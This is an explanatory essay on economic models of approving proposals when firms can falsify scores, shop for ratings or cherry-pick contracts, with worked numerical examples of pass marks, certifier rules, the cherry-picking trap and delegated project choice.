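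Suppose a programme is worth approving if its true score is at least 50, approval is worth £10 million to the firm, and each point the firm falsely adds to the score costs it £2 million. The firm will then pay to add up to five points. If the pass mark is 50, every programme with a true score between 45 and 50 will pass because the firm will falsify its score.

The policymaker can solve this by raising the pass mark to 55. A programme with a true score of 49 would then need six false points, costing £12 million, so its firm doesn't buy them. A programme with a true score of 52 needs only three, and its firm gains £4 million by buying them. As a result, all the good programmes pass and the bad ones fail. In general, the pass mark should be the highest score that a firm with a barely acceptable programme would pay to reach.

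This test relies on firms with good programmes falsifying their scores, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification. As in Jagadeesan and Viviano's model, the ministry could remove the incentive to falsify by approving programmes at random, with a probability that rises from 0 at a score of 50 to 100% at 55. But a programme with a score of 52 would then pass only 40% of the time. Its firm would be no better off, since a 40% chance of £10 million is worth the same £4 million, and the ministry would reject a good programme 60% of the time. Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that the best test always involves some productive falsification.

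Cheaper falsification makes the problem harder. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a false point costs only £150,000. Any firm with a true score above 33 will then pay to reach even a pass mark of 100, so a third of bad programmes will pass. The best test keeps the mark at 100 but also gives lower scores a small chance of approval, just large enough that firms gain nothing by falsifying. A firm with a true score of 40 would gain £1 million by buying 60 false points for £9 million, so the ministry gives that score a 10% chance of approval, which is worth the same £1 million. Good programmes still reach 100 and pass, while the share of bad programmes that pass falls from 33% to about 4%. If falsification is cheaper still and the average programme is not worth approving, the best test also has to reject some good programmes at random, and if falsification costs nothing, the test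 is worthless.

Selection also takes almost no effort, but it doesn't make a test worthless in the same way, because the firm can only present results it actually obtained.

A policymaker who can detect how much a proposer has falsified can design a better test. The more falsification there was, the less weight the policymaker gives a good score, which further discourages falsification. The test needs more grades than pass and fail to make full use of this. Detection helps most when falsification is cheap. Penalties also help honest firms with good programmes. If fines raised the cost of a false point from £2 million to £5 million, the ministry could lower the pass mark from 55 to 52, and fewer firms with good programmes would have to falsify their scores.

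The ministry also needs to know how easily each firm can falsify its score. Suppose a false point costs half of the firms £1 million and the other half £4 million, and the pass mark is 55. The first group can buy ten points, so its programmes pass with any true score above 45. The second group can buy only two and a half, so its good programmes with true scores between 50 and 52.5 fail. Passing now depends partly on a firm's ability to game the test, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

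In *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) ask whether the policymaker should also let proposers report information about themselves, such as how costly they find falsification. For a decision to approve or reject, a rule based on the score alone does at least as well as any rule that also uses these reports, provided that the second rule doesn't ask proposers to submit scores chosen at random. The ministry can therefore often rely on the score alone. The exception may matter if the ministry also cares about the money firms waste on falsification.

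### Who hires the certifier and what everyone may see

The ministry can stop ratings shopping by choosing the certifier for the firm, for example by drawing one at random from an approved list. The firm can still pay, as long as the fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on the verdict. A random draw also protects certifiers from pressure by large customers. In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for important clients, and in one sample of securities backed by risky mortgages, 12 arrangers brought in 80% of the business.

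Paying certifiers in advance is not enough if the firm can still choose which ratings are published. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that made issuers pay before an agency began its analysis. Bolton and colleagues found that this removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating but leaves the issuer free to suppress a bad one. In their model, also requiring agencies to publish every rating an issuer pays for gives the best result possible with the agencies' information. But an agency that gets the same fee whatever it does may put little work into the rating. The ministry would therefore need to check the certifiers' methods, perhaps by having a second certifier retest some programmes.

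A publication rule also makes the ratings more useful. If three independent certifiers have errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error in their average rating has a standard deviation of 5.8. If the ministry sees only the highest rating and subtracts the inflation, the figure is 7.5.

The number of certifiers should be fixed before the first rating. Suppose the firm must publish every rating but can decide whether to order a second after seeing the first. If it stops when the first is above the true value and otherwise orders another, the average it publishes will still be 2 points too high. The rule should also cover informal previews. Rating agencies have sold assessments of what a rating would probably be, and an issuer that dislikes the assessment can leave before getting an official rating. There would then be no public record of the assessment, as with private testing on Chatbot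 Arena. The ministry could require certifiers to report every firm that approaches them.

Whether to announce the pass mark depends on what the firm can do with it. Bolton and colleagues describe how an issuer with a bad rating can restructure its securities until one part is just safe enough for a good rating. In their model, this wastes money and misleads trusting investors. That is a reason not to publish a precise target, but secrecy can also harm good programmes. In the example with £2 million per false point, suppose the ministry kept the mark secret and firms thought it equally likely to be 52 or 58. Bad programmes would still almost never pass, but programmes with true scores between 50 and 55.5 would pass only half the time, because their firms would not pay to be sure of reaching 58. If the ministry announced a mark of 55, all of them would pass.

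The ministry can announce the mark but keep the details of the test secret, such as its questions and date. A manufacturer can program a car to detect the standard emissions test and run cleanly while it lasts, but would find it much harder to prepare the car for an unannounced test on an ordinary road.

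## Approving proposals the policymaker may be unable to evaluate

So far the ministry has been able to understand whatever the firm submitted, even if it didn't know how the firm had chosen it. But some proposals are too technical for the ministry to understand on its own. Suppose the firm offers the ministry a ten-year tutoring contract, which it could have written in many ways. The ministry may have a lawyer who understands the terms, or it may have to decide without knowing what they mean.

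Ali and colleagues study this situation in their model of the cherry-picking trap. It works as follows.

1. The firm sees a basket of workable contracts and knows what each is worth to itself and to the ministry.
2. It proposes one of them.
3. With probability λ the ministry is informed, and sees what the contract is worth to both sides. Otherwise it sees only that the firm has proposed something. The firm doesn't know which is the case.
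4. The ministry approves or rejects. If it rejects, both sides get zero.

An informed ministry approves any contract that benefits it. The firm therefore needs to consider only two contracts, its favourite in the whole basket (C) and its favourite among those that benefit both sides (M). If C would harm the ministry, only an uninformed ministry might approve it.

### An example with eight contracts

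In Ali and colleagues' example, a contract is worth x to the firm and 2 − x to the ministry, where x follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A contract drawn at random is worth 1 to each side on average, and 86% of contracts benefit both.

If the ministry never has expertise, the firm always proposes the contract with the largest x. The largest of K draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three contracts and 2.08 for four. With four or more contracts, the ministry expects to lose from whatever the firm proposes, so it rejects everything. If the ministry is always informed, the firm proposes M and the ministry approves it.

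Now suppose the basket holds eight contracts and the ministry has a one-in-four chance of being informed. An uninformed ministry cannot follow a simple policy:

- **If it always approved,** the firm would propose C whenever C was worth at least a third more to it than M. The ministry would lose on average, so it would do better to reject.
- **If it always rejected,** a harmful contract would never pass, and the firm would always propose M. Approving would then be safe, so the ministry would do better to approve.

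The only equilibrium is for the uninformed ministry to approve at random, with some probability α. The firm then proposes C if

(1 − λ) × α × C > (λ + (1 − λ) × α) × M.

The value of α has to make the firm propose harmful contracts just often enough that the uninformed ministry expects neither to gain nor to lose by approving. In this example α is about 0.17, and the firm gives in to temptation only if C is worth about three times as much to it as M. As a result, 84% of its proposals benefit both sides, but the ministry approves only 34% of all proposals. Out of 100 proposals, the outcomes are roughly these:

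| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits both sides | 32 | 52 |
| Harms the ministry | 2 | 14 |

With a statistical pass mark, the main danger from selection was that worthless proposals would pass. Here the ministry approves very few harmful contracts, and nearly all the damage comes from rejecting good ones. If the ministry judged its procedure only by how often it approved harmful contracts, it would think it was doing well.

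Larger baskets make this worse. As the number of contracts grows, the share of proposals that benefit both sides approaches 100%, but the approval rate in the example falls towards 25%, meaning only an informed ministry approves. In a large basket, M leaves the ministry with almost no gain, so even a tiny risk of a harmful contract is enough for an uninformed ministry to reject the proposal.

The approval rate falls less if the firm's potential gain is limited. Suppose the firm's best possible contract is worth three times as much to it as the best one that also benefits the ministry. If λ is one quarter, an uninformed ministry facing a very large basket approves one proposal in six, and the overall approval rate is about 38%.

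### What each side would gain from giving up some freedom

The table compares the equilibrium with other arrangements for the same eight contracts. Every contract is worth 2 to the two sides together, so their combined payoff depends only on how often the ministry approves.

| Arrangement | Firm | Ministry | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.10 | 34% |
| Firm commits to contracts that benefit both sides | 1.47 | 0.53 | 100% |
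| Contract drawn at random from the basket | 0.90 | 1.03 | 97% |
| Ministry commits to reject whatever it cannot evaluate | 0.37 | 0.13 | 25% |
| The same, and it approves only contracts worth at least 1 to it | 0.19 | 0.31 | 25% |

The firm's freedom to choose hurts the firm. It would earn about 55% more if it let a lottery pick the contract, because the ministry would then have no reason for suspicion. It would do even better if it could bind itself to propose only contracts that benefit both sides. A firm might come close to this by promising to compensate the ministry for any losses, but only if the losses eventually become visible.

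A lottery needs a complete list of contracts. If the firm can leave some out, it can fill the list with its favourites, and the lottery gives little protection.

The ministry also gains from commitment, as the last two rows show. If it commits to rejecting any proposal it cannot evaluate, the firm has no reason to propose a harmful contract. In this example the firm is worse off and the approval rate falls, though Ali and colleagues find other cases in which the ministry's commitment benefits both sides.

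### Refusing some good proposals on purpose

The last row of the table relies on an idea from *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010). In that model, the policymaker can always evaluate the proposal it receives, but doesn't know what else the proposer could have offered. The policymaker announces in advance which projects it will permit, and the proposer picks its favourite among those.

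Their original motive was merger policy. Suppose a firm could carry out either of two mergers. One raises its profits by 10 and costs consumers 2. The other raises profits by 6 and gives consumers 4. A regulator that wants the largest total gain prefers the second, but if it permits every merger with a positive total, the firm will propose the first. If the regulator permits only mergers that benefit consumers, the firm will propose the second. But when the first merger is the only one possible, this stricter rule blocks a total gain of 8.

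Armstrong and Vickers proved that if the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the policymaker should forbid some projects it would like to see go ahead. To be permitted, a project must be worth at least as much to the policymaker as the proposer's next-best permitted project would be on average. This minimum value usually rises if the proposer has more projects to choose from.

In the draft version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) solve an example in which each project's value to the proposer (u) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its value to the policymaker is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The number of projects is random, following a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the policymaker cares only about its own payoff, it should permit a project worth at least

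μu/(4 + μu).

With four projects on average, a project that the proposer values at 1 must be worth at least 0.5 to the policymaker to be approved, while one that the proposer values at 0.25 needs to be worth only 0.2. The table shows the policymaker's average payoff under this rule and three others.

| Average number of projects | Permit anything beneficial | Best single pass mark | Best rule | Policymaker sees every project and chooses |
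|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A single pass mark, about 0.35 for four projects and 0.57 for ten, is almost as good as the best rule, and the policymaker can apply it without knowing how much the proposer likes each project. More generally, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) showed in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that a suitable threshold guarantees the policymaker at least half of what it would get by seeing every project and choosing for itself.

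The policymaker has to stick to its pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.35 and a firm says that its only project is worth 0.3 to the ministry. The ministry will be tempted to make an exception, but once firms expect exceptions, they have no reason to offer anything better.

When a ministry is often uninformed, a stricter rule makes the firm more tempted to propose a harmful contract, because the permitted ones are less attractive to it. Ali and colleagues found that the ministry must then either reject more of the proposals it cannot evaluate or permit contracts that the firm likes better. The ministry may do best to aim for a contract other than its favourite.

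### More expertise

In the example with eight contracts, raising the chance that the ministry is informed from 25% to 50% doubles both sides' payoffs and raises the approval rate from 34% to 68%. The firm proposes harmful contracts as often as before, but because it is more likely to be caught, an uninformed ministry can approve about half of its proposals instead of a sixth without encouraging more harmful ones.

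This continues until the chance of being informed reaches about two thirds, when an uninformed ministry can safely approve everything. Until then, a firm has a reason to teach officials about its field, even though they will catch its harmful contracts more often. Ali and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for lobbying that consists of supplying information. Above two thirds, more expertise still helps the ministry but hurts the firm, because fewer of its harmful contracts get through.

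Expertise also affects how hard proposers work. If finding workable contracts takes effort, a firm works hardest when the ministry has the same two-thirds chance of being informed. A ministry with too few experts to reach that level in every field may therefore do better to concentrate them on some proposers than to spread them evenly. In the fields with more experts, it receives more proposals and gains more from each one.

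A more productive proposer can leave both sides worse off. In a version of the model where the firm searches over time, doubling the rate at which it finds contracts can make it hold out for one that benefits only itself. In one example, this makes the ministry more suspicious, which lowers the firm's payoff by 44% and the ministry's by 35%.

The ministry might also pay for an expert opinion on each proposal. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) considers a policymaker who knows how valuable each option is likely to be, can pay to inspect any of them, and faces a proposer who may misreport their values. Working out the best policy is computationally hard. But if consulting the proposer is free, at least one of two simple policies always achieves a third or more of the best possible payoff. The first is to ask for one proposal and inspect it. The second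 is to ignore the proposer and choose the option with the highest expected value, without inspecting anything. Inspection is most useful when good options are rare and the proposer knows which they are.

### Asking for several options

Some institutions require proposers to offer several options. For example, US federal hiring long followed a "rule of three", under which a personnel office put forward three candidates and a manager chose among them.

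Menus can help even a ministry with no expertise. If the firm must offer two contracts and the ministry picks one blindly, the firm offers its two favourites, and the average x is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K − 1/2. This average is below 2 when K is at most six, so the ministry can approve with a basket of six contracts instead of three.

With eight contracts and a one-in-four chance that the ministry is informed, however, the same requirement lowers the approval rate from about a third to a quarter. A firm limited to one proposal has to choose between pleasing an informed ministry and exploiting an uninformed one. With two proposals, it can do both by pairing a contract that benefits the ministry with one that harms it. An uninformed ministry rejects the whole menu because it might pick the harmful contract. The requirement hurts the firm but still helps the ministry slightly, because an informed ministry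 can always choose the good contract.

Ali and colleagues proved that in large baskets a broad enough menu restores trust, while one that is too narrow destroys it. In the exponential example, the threshold is 1/e, or about 37% of the basket. A ministry that suspects a firm of having 100 possible contracts would need to see at least 37 of them, and seeing only three would make agreement less likely. The firm must also be unable to pad the menu. Armstrong and Vickers point out that a firm with one real merger in mind could easily construct a second, slightly worse one.

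A policymaker who can evaluate everything it receives needs far fewer options. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) looked for the rule that minimizes the most a policymaker might lose by not knowing what was available. If the proposer can submit only one project, the policymaker should always approve a very good one and approve a weaker one with a probability that falls the more the proposer likes it.

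The ministry can do better if the firm may submit a second project. Suppose the firm's favourite is worth 1 to the firm and 0.3 to the ministry, and under the rule the ministry approves it half the time. The expected payoff is then 0.5 for the firm and 0.15 for the ministry. If the firm also submits a project worth 0.4 to itself and 0.9 to the ministry, the ministry can choose the first project one time in six and the second otherwise. This raises the ministry's expected payoff to 0.8 and leaves the firm's at 0.5. Guo and Shmaya proved that two projects are enough to achieve the lowest possible worst-case loss.

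The ministry can also develop its own options. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) models a proposer who can hide options from a policymaker who understands any option it sees. In this model, the policymaker does better when it has more options to fall back on, partly because it can threaten to choose the fallback the proposer likes least if the proposer hides something.

### Assumptions behind the trap

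The result depends on the firm not knowing whether the ministry is informed. If the firm could tell, it would propose its favourite contract to every uninformed ministry, and an uninformed ministry facing eight contracts would reject every proposal. The model also assumes that a ministry has either full expertise or none. A ministry that understands half the clauses in a contract may be able to rule out the worst contracts, which should make it more willing to approve.

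A lottery restores trust only because the average contract in the model benefits the ministry. If the average contract were harmful, an uninformed ministry would reject even one drawn at random.

Policymakers also need to reason correctly about why the firm chose this contract. An earlier experiment, *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people account for selection, and respond more strongly when it works against them than when it works in their favour. But the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment did not discount selected evidence enough. A ministry that made the same mistake would approve more good contracts and more harmful ones than the model predicts. The model has not been tested directly. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when senators suspected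 President Wilson's motives, but the rejection has many other explanations.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the firm makes one proposal and never returns. A firm that expects to sell to the ministry again has a reason to avoid harmful contracts if the ministry eventually finds out what it approved. This may not restore trust completely. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2025) models an administrator who repeatedly funds an agency that may divert the money. The administrator audits agencies with middling reputations and stops funding any that it catches. Cheaper audits make it worthwhile to fund agencies with worse reputations, but they also raise the reputation an agency needs to keep its funding. For agencies that would have been audited anyway, cheaper audits benefit the administrator, but less of the spending is carried out in the long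 run. Diverting money is a different offence from choosing a self-serving contract, but a ministry that relies on reputation could face a similar trade-off.
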